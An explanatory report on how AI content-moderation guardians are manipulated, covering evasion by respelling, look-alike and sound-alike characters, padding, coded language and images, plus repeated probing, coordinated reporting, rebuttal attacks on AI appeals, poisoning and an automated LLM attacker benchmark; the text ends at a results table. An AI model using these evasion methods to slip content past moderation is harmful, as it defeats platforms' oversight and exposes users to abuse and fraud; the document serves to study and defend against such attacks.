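# How well AI content moderators resist deliberate manipulation through feedback and queries

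## What is an AI moderation guardian, and where can outsiders influence it?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, messages and images an online platform or community allows, and what happens to the rest. A short history published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in July 2026 describes the early automated tools as spam filters, lists of banned words and hash matching, which recognises copies of material already identified as illegal. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI to find and remove violent extremist content as "fairly recent". Three years later the pandemic cut the human moderation workforce just as social media use rose, and platforms extended automation to cover the gap and kept it afterwards. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers as the first line of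 moderation on almost all major platforms, with people left mostly to review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

A moderation guardian is an AI system that judges content or conduct against a policy and triggers or recommends a moderation decision. This includes both a filter that deletes a comment on its own and a tool that only adds the comment to a volunteer's queue. Most people who encounter a guardian are just trying to post something, but a few try to get a particular wrong decision from it. How much they can achieve depends first on the type of guardian and which of its inputs they control.

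### Four kinds of guardian

The simplest kind is the scoring classifier, which gives each post a number, such as 0.83 for hate speech. The platform removes or queues posts that score above a threshold it chooses. To build a classifier, a company turns its policy into annotation guidelines, has people label examples using them, and fits a model to the labels. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderation by precedent, treats this as the traditional approach. The finished model contains a statistical summary of how annotators applied the policy, but not the policy itself. A post can therefore clearly break the policy and still score low if the training data included nothing like it.

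A guard model is a language model trained to label text or images as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, an early and widely copied example, uses a list of harm categories such as violence and self-harm. These lists leave out most of what a particular organisation cares about. For example, no standard safety list has a category for refunds, but Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

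In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) use that case to argue for guard models that accept whatever rules the operator writes. Their model, also called DynaGuard, takes a policy and a conversation as input and returns pass or fail, with an explanation if the operator wants one. For training data, they wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, combined these into 40,000 policies and generated conversations that kept or broke each policy. The test set has 543 separately crafted conversations under rules that do not occur in training. The measure is F1, which is high only if a guardian both catches most violations and is usually right when it flags. DynaGuard's largest version scored 73.1 out of 100, against 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. On six conventional safety benchmarks, its lead over Llama Guard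 3 was much narrower, 81.1 against 72.1 on average, so its advantage lies mostly in applying unfamiliar rules. The test results call for some caution because the same team built the model and the test. The setting also differs from a quarrelsome forum, since DynaGuard checks what a chatbot tells its users.

The third kind uses a general-purpose language model without the special training. An operator gives the model the written policy and the post and asks for a decision, which Neumann and colleagues call policy-as-prompt. Reddit's Rules Hub is a current example. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes how it uses language models to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule, while the older Automod tool looks for specific words and patterns. Volunteer moderators still write the rules. They choose whether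 a suspected violation goes to their queue, is filtered or is removed automatically, and they can test a rule on old posts before turning it on. Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities and says it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

Written policies are attractive because operators can change them quickly. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, writes that an operator can fix a flaw by revising the policy text, where a classifier would need retraining. He co-founded a company that sells such a system, though the point hardly depends on his word. But text gives operators only loose control over a model. Minor changes in the wording or presentation of a policy can alter decisions on the same content, according to *Case as Judge*. Neumann and colleagues add that the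 policy is only one layer in a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over the moderator's. The model also receives the post as text, in the same input as the policy. This allows prompt injection, where someone writes content so that the model will treat it as an instruction.

Explanations from such systems need careful handling because some are written after the decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) prompts the model for a decision, then prompts it again for two or three sentences of explanation and exact quotations from the policy. DynaGuard generates its reasoning before the verdict in reasoning mode and its explanation afterwards in fast mode. A moderator comparing the two kinds of explanation may not notice any difference.

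The fourth kind is an agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a sequence of actions whose order and number a language model determines as it goes. A guardian built this way can look up an account's history, ask questions, and then remove a post or suspend a user. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, built one called Bot-Mod for social networks whose members are themselves AI agents. A conventional filter screens each post, and Bot-Mod takes the posts that clear it:

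1. From the post alone, a language model assigns a probability to each of five intents: honest participation, hidden promotion, pushing a narrative, eliciting secrets or actions, and spam.
2. Bot-Mod sends the poster a question from a fixed set of three.
3. The language model computes how probable the answer's exact wording would be if the poster had each of the five intents, and subtracts how probable a typical answer would be under the same assumption.
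4. Intents that explain the answer unusually well gain probability. The questioning stops once the probabilities have settled, or when the questions run out.

The third step is there because a model that simply reads the answers and rates their honesty can be fooled by answers written to sound honest. Bot-Mod does not rate how honest they sound. On data derived from Moltbook, a network of this kind, Bot-Mod scored a composite F1 of 0.736, 22% above the best alternative, and 0.684 on material unlike its training data, 14% above the best alternative. It classifies any intent outside the five as the closest of them, even if the fit is poor.

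Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested a guardian agent that reads the messages AI agents on a shared task send one another, and ends the whole run if one of them appears to be working against the rest. The guardian reduced the share of harmful target actions that a corrupted agent brought about by 27% to 63% in relative terms, depending on the underlying model. Over 500 runs per environment with no attacker, a language model rated the quality of the resulting plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without. The guardian therefore did not noticeably harm honest work, although an average quality rating is a poor measure of how often it stopped an honest run.

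These agents watch other machines. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider proposes a bot for human communities that has administrator powers and follows a readable constitution written by the members. He came to the idea reluctantly, because he had long preferred software that always gives the same output for the same input. Fixed rules are predictable, but people find ways to follow them to the letter while defeating their purpose. A guardian that considers the purpose of a rule closes some of those gaps, but its output varies, and a well-chosen input may sway it.

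### One post, from screening to retraining

Large platforms rarely rely on a single guardian. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about moderation at Meta, describes pipelines that combine classifiers, human review and changing policies. Details differ between platforms, but a simplified pipeline is enough to show the five things an outsider can influence: the content, repeated submissions, reports and votes, arguments and appeals, and the training data.

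Someone might try to sell a supplement on a health forum that bans advertising by posting what looks like a personal story about recovering from an illness. A classifier that needs little compute screens the post first. The poster controls everything about this input, including the spelling, the wording, the picture and any text inside the picture. Evasion means altering violating content so that the guardian lets it through but people still understand it. It requires no access beyond the text box that every user has.

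Suppose the score falls in a doubtful range, so the post goes to a language model with the forum's written policy, and the model removes it. The seller now knows that this version failed. A second version with a softer ending may fail too, and a third may stay up. By resubmitting, the seller can learn what the guardian allows. Each attempt can look ordinary on its own, and a guardian that scores each post separately has no record of the series.

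The third version is now public, and other members can report it or vote it down, which lets an honest community catch what its software missed. Reports may move the post up a moderator's queue or hide it until someone has reviewed it. But the platform receives only a count, a stated reason and some account names. Coordinated reporting, in which many accounts report a target together to get it penalised whether or not it broke the rules, therefore produces the same kind of record as real outrage. One person can produce that record alone by running many accounts that are counted as separate people, which is called a fake-identity attack or Sybil attack.

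A human moderator then works through the queue. Outsiders have considerable influence over what is in the queue and how long it is, but they do not control the moderator.

If the moderator removes the post, the seller can appeal and supply an argument. It matters whether a person or an AI decides the appeal. EFF, in a second post from July 2026, recommends that human moderators decide appeals promptly. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) leaves the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts to people, while Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that often the only way to contest a wrongful ban is through more AI. When a language model decides the appeal, the seller's argument goes directly into that model. A false argument meant to reverse a correct decision is called a rebuttal attack.

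Outsiders can, lastly, influence what the guardian learns. Reviewers' decisions, successful appeals and reports may become labels for its next version, so an outsider who can influence those labels can influence decisions about future posts. Corrupting the data or feedback a guardian learns from, so that its later decisions change, is called poisoning. Poisoning does not always require retraining. *Case as Judge* proposes a design in which stored precedents vote on each new post they resemble closely enough, and operators change policy by relabelling the precedents. A wrong label in that design would affect the votes immediately.

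### What attackers want and what they know

The seller wants violating content to pass. Other attackers want a rival, a critic or a minority penalised for posts that broke no rule. Relabelling violating content as acceptable is called whitewashing, and the reverse is called smearing. A third aim is to wear the system down, largely regardless of how any single decision comes out. Enough doubtful posts, reports and appeals will use up reviewers' time, and enough wrongful removals may persuade a community to loosen the guardian's settings or switch it off.

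Attackers differ in what they know about the guardian, as well as in what they want. They usually start out seeing only its decision, such as whether a post stayed up. Some services also return a score, which is far more useful because it shows whether an edit helped even when the decision stayed the same. A black-box attacker sees only decisions or scores, and none of the guardian's internals. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the guardian's outputs or designs it around known defences.

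The policy text is hard to keep secret because members need the rules in order to follow them and to contest removals. The instructions a moderator gives the model can differ from the public rules, however, and Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators prefer not to disclose them for fear of making circumvention easier. Explanations also reveal policy. When Hoover and colleagues passed DynaGuard's explanations to a chatbot that had broken an instruction and let it try again, the chatbot's accuracy on a standard instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. A seller whose advertisement has just been removed could likewise use an explanation to revise it and try again.

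Attackers have the most access when they can get the model itself. Anyone can download DynaGuard's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Its developers count this as an advantage because a hospital or bank can run the model without sending data elsewhere. An attacker can run it too, and test posts as often as needed without sending the platform anything suspicious. The attacker still can't be sure what will get past the platform, because the download doesn't include its thresholds, its exact policy prompt or the other stages of its pipeline.

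### Counting the errors

A guardian can let violating content through, which is a false negative, or flag or remove permitted content, which is a false positive. For example, on a platform with 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 0.5% violate the rules, a guardian might catch 90% of the violations and flag 1% of the permitted posts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating posts | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
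| Permitted posts | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 14,450 flags, only 4,500 (31%) are correct. The rest fall on people who did nothing wrong. Permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate on permitted posts produces more false flags than a high success rate on violating posts produces correct ones. If a person spends a minute checking each flag, the day's queue takes about 240 hours.

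The share of violations caught (90%) is called recall, and the share of flags that are right (31%) is precision. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 46 out of 100 here. The same guardian has an F1 of 94 on a test set in which half the posts are violations. A benchmark F1 score therefore means little without the share of violations in the test set.

Accuracy alone is even more misleading. This guardian makes the right decision on just under 99% of posts, but software that approved every post would be right on 99.5%. Software that deleted every post would have no false negatives. Governance quality, meaning how accurately, consistently and fairly a guardian applies the community's rules, therefore has to account for both missed violations and wrongful penalties. A stricter threshold usually reduces missed violations but increases wrongful penalties,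 and an attacker can try to cause either.

Published figures often leave out some of a system's errors. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that Facebook's AI had flagged 99 percent of the ISIS and Al Qaida content the company removed, and had done so before any person saw it. That figure excludes terrorist content that everyone missed and innocent posts that were deleted. EFF, citing documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reports that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content "77 percent of the time", while its systems also failed to detect hate speech in many instances. The 77 percent is probably the share of deletions that were wrong. The wording could also mean the share of nonviolent Arabic posts that were deleted, but that would have left very little Arabic on the platform. Either way, the errors fell heavily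 on Arabic speakers, which an overall false-positive rate of 1 percent can completely conceal.

### Manipulation and ordinary error

The mistaken bans that Constantin describes, and most of the 9,950 wrong flags in the example, happen without an attacker. Dialect, irony, news reports about violence and thin training data in smaller languages are enough to cause them. Deliberate manipulation means that someone chose an input because it would produce a wrong decision, or tried inputs until one did. Ordinary errors and manipulation overlap in practice because manipulators look for ordinary errors to exploit. For example, a spammer who finds a phrase that a classifier misreads will put it in every advertisement, so an error that had affected only the people who happened to use the phrase becomes much more frequent.

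Manipulation therefore needs its own measure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong decision the attacker wanted. Suppose that 100 of the day's 5,000 violating posts come from one group that has learned to disguise them. If 80 get through, the group's success rate is 80%, but the guardian's overall recall falls only from 90% to 88.6%, which a busy platform could easily mistake for normal daily variation. If a second group gets all 50 of the rival's innocent posts it targets flagged, the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.005%.

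Manipulation also can't always be detected by inspecting one act at a time. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a study of shared knowledge bases run by AI agents, discusses coordinated networks in which every participant follows the procedure correctly and the abuse lies only in the combined pattern. It calls the resulting limit on rule-based governance a "conduct-gaming ceiling". For example, fifty reports against one post may come from a campaign or from fifty people who were disgusted by it. The paper's simulation could assign each item a true quality score in advance, but the paper acknowledges that a working system has no such scores. Experimenters also know which inputs were attacks because they made them, while a platform has to infer this from behaviour, usually after the decision has taken effect.

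## How does disguised content get past a moderation classifier?

In the simplest evasion, a user makes a single attempt to get a violating post past the classifier by changing its spelling, wording or format. Readers may still recognize the violation immediately while the classifier misses it, because people and classifiers use different information.

A scoring classifier may learn to associate violations with features that are not what makes a text harmful. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a common curse word to friendly sentences and scored them with Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of comments. The score for "I love you" rose from 0.02 to 0.77. A classifier that depends this heavily on one word is likely to miss an insult when that word is made unrecognisable.

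Software also splits each text into tokens, the units a model processes. Older classifiers mostly used whole words as tokens and replaced every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker. Language models use shorter fragments, so they can represent any word, but a respelled insult breaks into different fragments from the usual spelling. Look-alike letters cause a similar problem. The Latin and Cyrillic letters that look like "a" have different numerical codes, so the model receives them as unrelated symbols even though they look the same to a reader.

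Training data also contain few disguised examples, so a model may treat unfamiliar forms arbitrarily. One detector that Gröndahl and colleagues tested had learned to associate words outside its vocabulary with harmless text. Such words made up over 40% of the average tweet in a set of rude but non-hateful tweets, which explains the detector's unusually high accuracy of 89% on that set. Misspelling a slur would therefore have made this detector more likely to classify a post as harmless.

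### What each disguise removes

Changed spellings and look-alike characters remove the token the classifier was trained on. People can usually still understand the message from the shape of the word, its sound and the rest of the sentence. Sound-alike substitutes work in much the same way.

Adding innocuous words to a violating post can get it past a moderation classifier, because many classifiers score the balance of cues across the whole post. The violating passage stays the same, so readers still get the message as long as they can tell it apart from the padding.

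A writer can paraphrase a hostile message to remove the hostile words and rely on readers to infer the meaning. Communities can also use coded language, in which an ordinary word or symbol has a second meaning that members know. Outsiders may miss that meaning, and so may a classifier whose training data included only the ordinary one.

Someone can disguise a post by writing it in a language in which the classifier has seen fewer labelled examples, but they lose readers who don't know that language. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem indirectly, using evasive Chinese shop listings. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 38.6% on the texts, about the same as a Qwen model with 7 billion, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Llama's limited Chinese. The test did not involve anyone switching languages to escape detection, but it does show how much worse a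 large model can perform outside its stronger languages.

A text classifier can't detect text inside an image unless other software extracts it first. Content is harder to catch when its meaning is split between a caption and a picture, so that neither breaks a rule by itself. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents DUO, a tool that generates such items in English and Chinese, covering hate speech, malicious advertising and pornography. The researchers tested commercial moderation software from Google, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, along with two research models. Up to 100% of the generated items passed the commercial software, and up to 94.1% passed the research models. These are the worst results, not averages, and DUO starts from very simple sentence templates, so the figures show that the weakness existed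 in 2023 but don't measure how often real users got content past moderation this way.

### Perspective and the early hate-speech detectors

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first tests of this kind on a commercial system. Perspective's developers, Google and its sister company Jigsaw, had just opened a demo website where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. The researchers took nine of the site's sample phrases, which scored between 79% and 91%, and misspelled or broke up the offensive words. The altered phrases scored between 2% and 20%.

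The researchers could see the score after each attempt and kept trying until it dropped, so the nine results show what a patient person could achieve, not how often a typical disguise works. The study also found the opposite error when it added "not" to the insults, which reversed their meaning but left the scores between 65% and 84%. Both errors evidently occurred because Perspective reacted to the insulting words and took little account of the sentence around them.

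Gröndahl and colleagues tested the problem more systematically by rebuilding seven hate-speech detectors from four earlier papers. Five detectors worked from words and two from short runs of characters. They then applied six automatic changes to the hateful texts in each test set. Two changes altered words, two altered the spaces between words, and two added unrelated words at the end. They measured each detector's F1 score for the hateful class. Because they left the harmless texts unchanged, any fall in F1 comes from hateful texts that the detector now missed.

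Removing the spaces turned each message into one long unknown word, and F1 fell to 0.01 or lower for all five word-based detectors. The two character-based detectors fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56, because many of the character runs they relied on were still there. Reading characters helped less against padding, because the added words were spelled normally. When Gröndahl and colleagues appended between 10 and 50 ordinary words, F1 for these two detectors dropped to between 0.47 and 0.50.

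By then, Google had updated Perspective and largely fixed the published examples. The nine altered phrases from 2017 now scored between 0.38 and 0.94. But the update didn't fix the wider weakness. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added a single positive word, all nine phrases scored below 0.40, the range that Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic.

Later evidence on Perspective is mixed. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a move to multilingual models that process text character by character, and shows test comments with up to half of their characters altered. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious failures in several categories of toxic language after that update. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) claims that Perspective has not significantly improved since the 2017 study. That claim is hard to reconcile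 with the retest of the nine phrases, but it may well be right about negated insults, which are the paper's main focus.

### Sound-alike and look-alike Chinese

Much of the newer testing uses Chinese, which gives writers plenty of ways to disguise text. Many characters sound the same or nearly the same, and many can be split into parts that are characters themselves.

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, after replacing about 30% of the content with sound-alike characters or emoji. The F1 score of a filter that looked for listed offensive words fell from 0.300 to 0.003. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, fell from 0.796 to 0.727 on sound-alikes and to 0.754 on emoji. Three smaller language models trained to detect offensive Chinese, the closest in the study to guard models,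 lost 0.022 to 0.043 on sound-alikes and 0.040 to 0.075 on emoji when given only the text. These automatic substitutions therefore made the word filter almost useless but lowered the language models' scores only modestly.

Some of the correct verdicts came from misreadings, but a score based only on labels still counts them as successes. For example, GPT-4o flagged one disguised sentence as offensive but explained part of it as a reference to domestic violence, which the human annotator did not find.

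Substitutions made by software are more predictable than those people make. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, all containing sound-alike substitutions. Half were offensive, and the rest contained harmless wordplay or typing errors. On this dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, the best model was OpenAI's o3-mini, with an F1 score of 0.672. It missed 114 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless ones. GPT-4o missed 141 and wrongly flagged 6.

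The type of substitute made a large difference, as the F1 scores of two Qwen models show:

| What replaced the original characters | Offensive posts | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other Chinese characters | 169 | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| Latin letters | 50 | 0.891 | 0.842 |
| Digits | 13 | 0.741 | 0.815 |
| A mixture | 18 | 0.875 | 0.710 |

The models handled substituted Latin letters fairly well. These letters usually spell out the pronunciation and look out of place in a Chinese sentence. Substituted Chinese characters caused most of the trouble, possibly because the new sentence can still make sense but be about something else. The digit and mixture rows are based on too few posts to support much of a conclusion.

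Asking ordinary models to reason step by step made them worse at detecting disguised content. GPT-4o's recall, for example, fell from 43.6% to 37.2%. One post sounds like an insult when read aloud, but its written characters form a harmless remark about a building sheltered from the wind. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the written remark instead of the spoken insult and concluded that nobody had been insulted.

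All of these models now have successors. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on visual disguises. They split characters into their visible parts or replaced them with similar shapes from other scripts, then compared each model's decisions on the original and disguised posts. The 980 posts produced 176,916 comparisons across models, prompts and formats.

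Disguising posts raised the models' miss rate on harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and their rate of wrongly flagging other posts by 4.7 points. When the disguise covered both the key words and the surrounding text, the miss rate rose by 12.5 points. The models misjudged 24.3% of the posts they had judged correctly before disguise, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. Part of the 24.3% therefore looks like instability rather than a consistent shift in the attacker's favour.

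The labels are a weak point in this study. Two annotators agreed only moderately at first, and the models matched the final labels for only about 65% of the undisguised posts in a balanced subset. The measured change is more trustworthy than the accuracy levels because each disguised post is compared with its own original.

Warning the models that text might be disguised barely helped. For look-alike characters from other scripts, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the disguise rose from 76.2% to 77.6% with the warning. Current models still make mistakes on look-alike text, although these averages are nowhere near the total failures of 2018. The tests used general-purpose models with written instructions, so they provide little direct evidence about dedicated guard models. They also did not include padding with innocent words.

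### When the guardian finds the content but not the rule

Sellers may disguise a violation in a product listing by only hinting at a medical benefit, cropping out a disclaimer or misspelling a banned claim. EVADE-Bench tests models on 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese shopping platforms, covering products such as weight-loss aids and health supplements. Each model received the relevant advertising rules and had to choose every violation category that applied, or none.

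Xu and colleagues tested 26 models. When an answer counted as correct if it included at least one right category, the best scores were 54.6% on text, from DeepSeek-R1, and 58.8% on images, from Claude 3.7. Human experts reached about 69% on both. These scores understate how well such models would do on ordinary listings, because Xu and colleagues had removed every item on which all their screening models agreed, leaving items that were hard even for the experts.

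In a sample of 100 mistakes by GPT-4o, the model had correctly detected the relevant content in 79, so those errors had little to do with disguise. It failed to find the rule that applied in 46 of the 79 and misunderstood the rule in the other 33. Missing or false information in the listing accounted for 13 mistakes, and hidden or distorted content for 4.

The small Qwen model's score on text also rose, from 38.5% to 53.2%, when Xu and colleagues merged overlapping categories into one set of instructions, even though the new instructions were much longer. Someone trying to evade a guardian that follows a written policy may therefore not need to disguise a claim well if it falls between two badly separated rules.

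### Does heavy disguise defeat itself?

Disguise should have a limit, because a message that nobody understands can't insult anyone or sell anything. The experiments partly support this. Xiao and colleagues capped substitution at 30% because more made sentences difficult to understand. Wang and colleagues excluded extreme character splitting because readers could no longer identify the intended phrase.

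But text can be altered considerably before it reaches that limit. In SinoGlyphBench, two annotators each looked at 572 altered characters without any context and named the original in 99% of responses. These were single characters from a hand-checked list, so the result doesn't show how easily people would read a whole post. The RedNote posts are better evidence of that because real users wrote them for other people to read. Three native speakers labelled the posts independently and agreed closely on which were offensive (a kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The collectors had already dropped posts that were unclear without their context, which will have made agreement easier.

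How heavily an attacker can disguise content depends on the audience. A supplement seller on a health forum needs strangers to understand the advertisement, and any extra effort needed to read it probably loses customers. A group with its own vocabulary can disguise its content much more heavily, because its members already know what the words mean. The need to be understood therefore limits the use of badly mangled text much more than the use of codes.

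### Restoring the text, and where that stops working

Text normalisation converts a post to a standard form before the classifier judges it. Software can replace look-alike letters with the usual ones, delete stray symbols, repair spacing, correct spelling and extract words from images. Some of these steps work very well. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed all spaces during both training and testing, attacks that added or deleted spaces became nearly useless. Their character-based detectors scored between 0.72 and 0.74 under these attacks, only slightly below the original 0.75.

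Spelling correction helps less because it requires guesswork. On text with deliberate typing errors, a spell-checker raised one character-based detector's score from 0.60 to 0.68. One word-based detector recovered from 0.23 to only 0.43, far below its original 0.69. Hosseini and colleagues had already warned that correction might increase false alarms, since it can turn an innocent misspelling into an insult.

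*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) addresses that risk for Chinese sound-alikes. Its method first searches a post for strings that sound like words on a list of toxic terms. A language model then uses the context to discard matches that are not toxic, and the software replaces the rest with the toxic terms they sound like. The filtering step is essential because half of the posts in PCR-ToxiCN contain a substitution but are harmless. A tool that replaced every match would penalise people for puns and typing errors.

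Guo and colleagues also tried giving the guardian the original text along with its pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters. With pinyin added, GPT-4o caught 16 more of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 3 more harmless ones. Xiao and colleagues had earlier written that pinyin lowered performance on disguised sentences for every model, but their figures for GPT-4o show a small gain, from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions. The losses came from the smaller models, so the technique seems to depend on how well a model already handles pinyin.

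Showing the model a picture of the text preserves shapes that tokens lose. In SinoGlyphBench, this helped with symbols from other scripts, where the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was disguised rose from 76.2% to 80.7%. But for characters split into parts, the share fell from 83.6% to 78.1%. A platform clearly can't fix every disguise by switching to images, though the comparison is inexact because the picture tests covered ten of the twelve models.

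Developers can also train on disguised text. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents ServiceNow's guard model, describes adding typing errors, digit substitutions and paraphrases to the training data. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that training on disguised text improved detection of disguised Korean without reducing performance on ordinary text.

All of these methods try to recover the writer's original words, but coded language often isn't a disguised version of other words. One offensive sentence in ToxiCloakCN uses the name of a chocolate egg as a slur for overweight women. The name is not a sound-alike for anything, so even perfect normalisation would have left it unchanged. GPT-4o interpreted the sentence as a joke about a toy, which is a reasonable reading for anyone who doesn't know the slang.

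Commercial services have the same difficulty. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that all five missed too much implicit hate speech that relies on coded messages, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate. They also flagged too much counter-speech and too many slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Adding each new code word to a blocklist would probably also block harmless posts, including those that use the word innocently or quote it to object to it. To tell these uses apart, a moderator needs to know who is speaking, to whom, and what the word currently means in that community, and the post contains very little of that information.

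## What can an attacker learn by querying a guardian repeatedly?

Most of the tests described so far submitted each disguised post only once. In practice, someone whose post is removed can use the guardian's response to revise it and submit it again.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes users probing the chat filter on a gaming platform with many child users. The filter replaces blocked words with # signs before a message appears. The researchers recorded about 2 million messages from 105,214 users in four games, then read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven messages masked. These users reworded a masked message or split it over their next few lines, and some tried one variant after another to find out what would appear. Because the sample covers only users whose messages were often masked, it shows that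 people probe a live filter but not how common probing is or how often it works.

### What each kind of answer gives away

An attacker who sees only the guardian's decision learns only whether it removed the post. If the supplement seller softens a removed advertisement and the guardian removes the new version too, the seller can't tell whether the change helped. With a score, the seller might see a drop from 0.95 to 0.81. The post is still above the threshold of 0.70, but the seller knows the edit helped and can keep it while looking for another. A stated reason saves the attacker even more work because it can identify the claim or sentence to change.

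Roblox's masks reveal more than a decision but less than a reason, since they show where in the message the filter found a problem. Newer guard models can give much more detail. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a model that returns a label, the categories violated and a written explanation. The model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists the words or phrases that made a text unsafe. These details help an attacker only if the platform passes them on.

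Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put numbers on this. They measure leakage in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. If each answer leaks *I* bits about what the attacker wants to know, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of *ε*, the number of queries needed is roughly

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) ÷ I

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the numerator is about 10, so an attacker needs about 1,000 queries if each answer leaks 0.01 bits and about 100 if each leaks 0.1 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, which can't be right in general. An answer that directly reveals a yes-or-no fact leaks one bit, and the attacker needs only one query to learn that fact, but the formula gives a minimum of about ten. The formula makes more sense as an approximation for answers that each leak a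 little.

Their experiments on seven language models fit that reading. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a few dozen when they could read its full reasoning. The attacks targeted chatbots' safeguards and hidden or deleted text, so the counts may not apply to moderation. The formula held only for attackers who revised each query in light of earlier answers. Those who tried rewordings without using the answers needed far more queries, and seeing the probabilities or reasoning helped them little.

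### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each rewrite of a violating post has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* rewrites passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three rewrites and 46% for twelve. The guardian still stops 95% of individual submissions, so its usual statistics would not reveal the problem.

These figures are too low if the attacker learns between tries. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points after each failure, the attacker has a 20% chance of getting through within three tries and an 88% chance within twelve. The two-point rise is only an illustration, but any steady improvement raises the chance above the figure for blind retries.

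Assuming that retries are independent can overestimate the success of people who don't learn from the guardian's answers. The 5% miss rate might be an average over twenty posts, one of which the guardian always misses and nineteen of which it always catches. Resubmitting those nineteen with trivial changes would then never work. Retries work when the changes alter the guardian's decision, and its answers help the attacker find such changes.

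### Twelve rounds against current models

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ran a guided search of this kind against language models acting as guardians. The researchers started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post disguised its meaning and had escaped moderation until users reported it. The posts covered advertising that draws people off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had hidden the meaning. The researchers then sorted the posts by intent and disguise into 229 clusters of about 22 posts each.

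A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, played the attacker. Each round went as follows:

1. The attacking model rewrote every post in a cluster according to one shared strategy.
2. The guardian passed or blocked each rewrite and gave a short reason.
3. The attacking model compared each rewrite with its original and scored from 1 to 5 how well the violating meaning had survived.
4. It then read all the results, including the guardian's reasons, and proposed a new strategy. The new strategy replaced the old one only if it scored higher on the same posts.

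After twelve rounds, a rewrite counted as a success only if the guardian passed it and it scored at least 3 for preserving the original meaning. Without the meaning requirement, the attacker could have succeeded by deleting the violation. As a baseline, Jian and colleagues also gave each guardian the original posts.

| Guardian | Original posts missed | Attack success after 12 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
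| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

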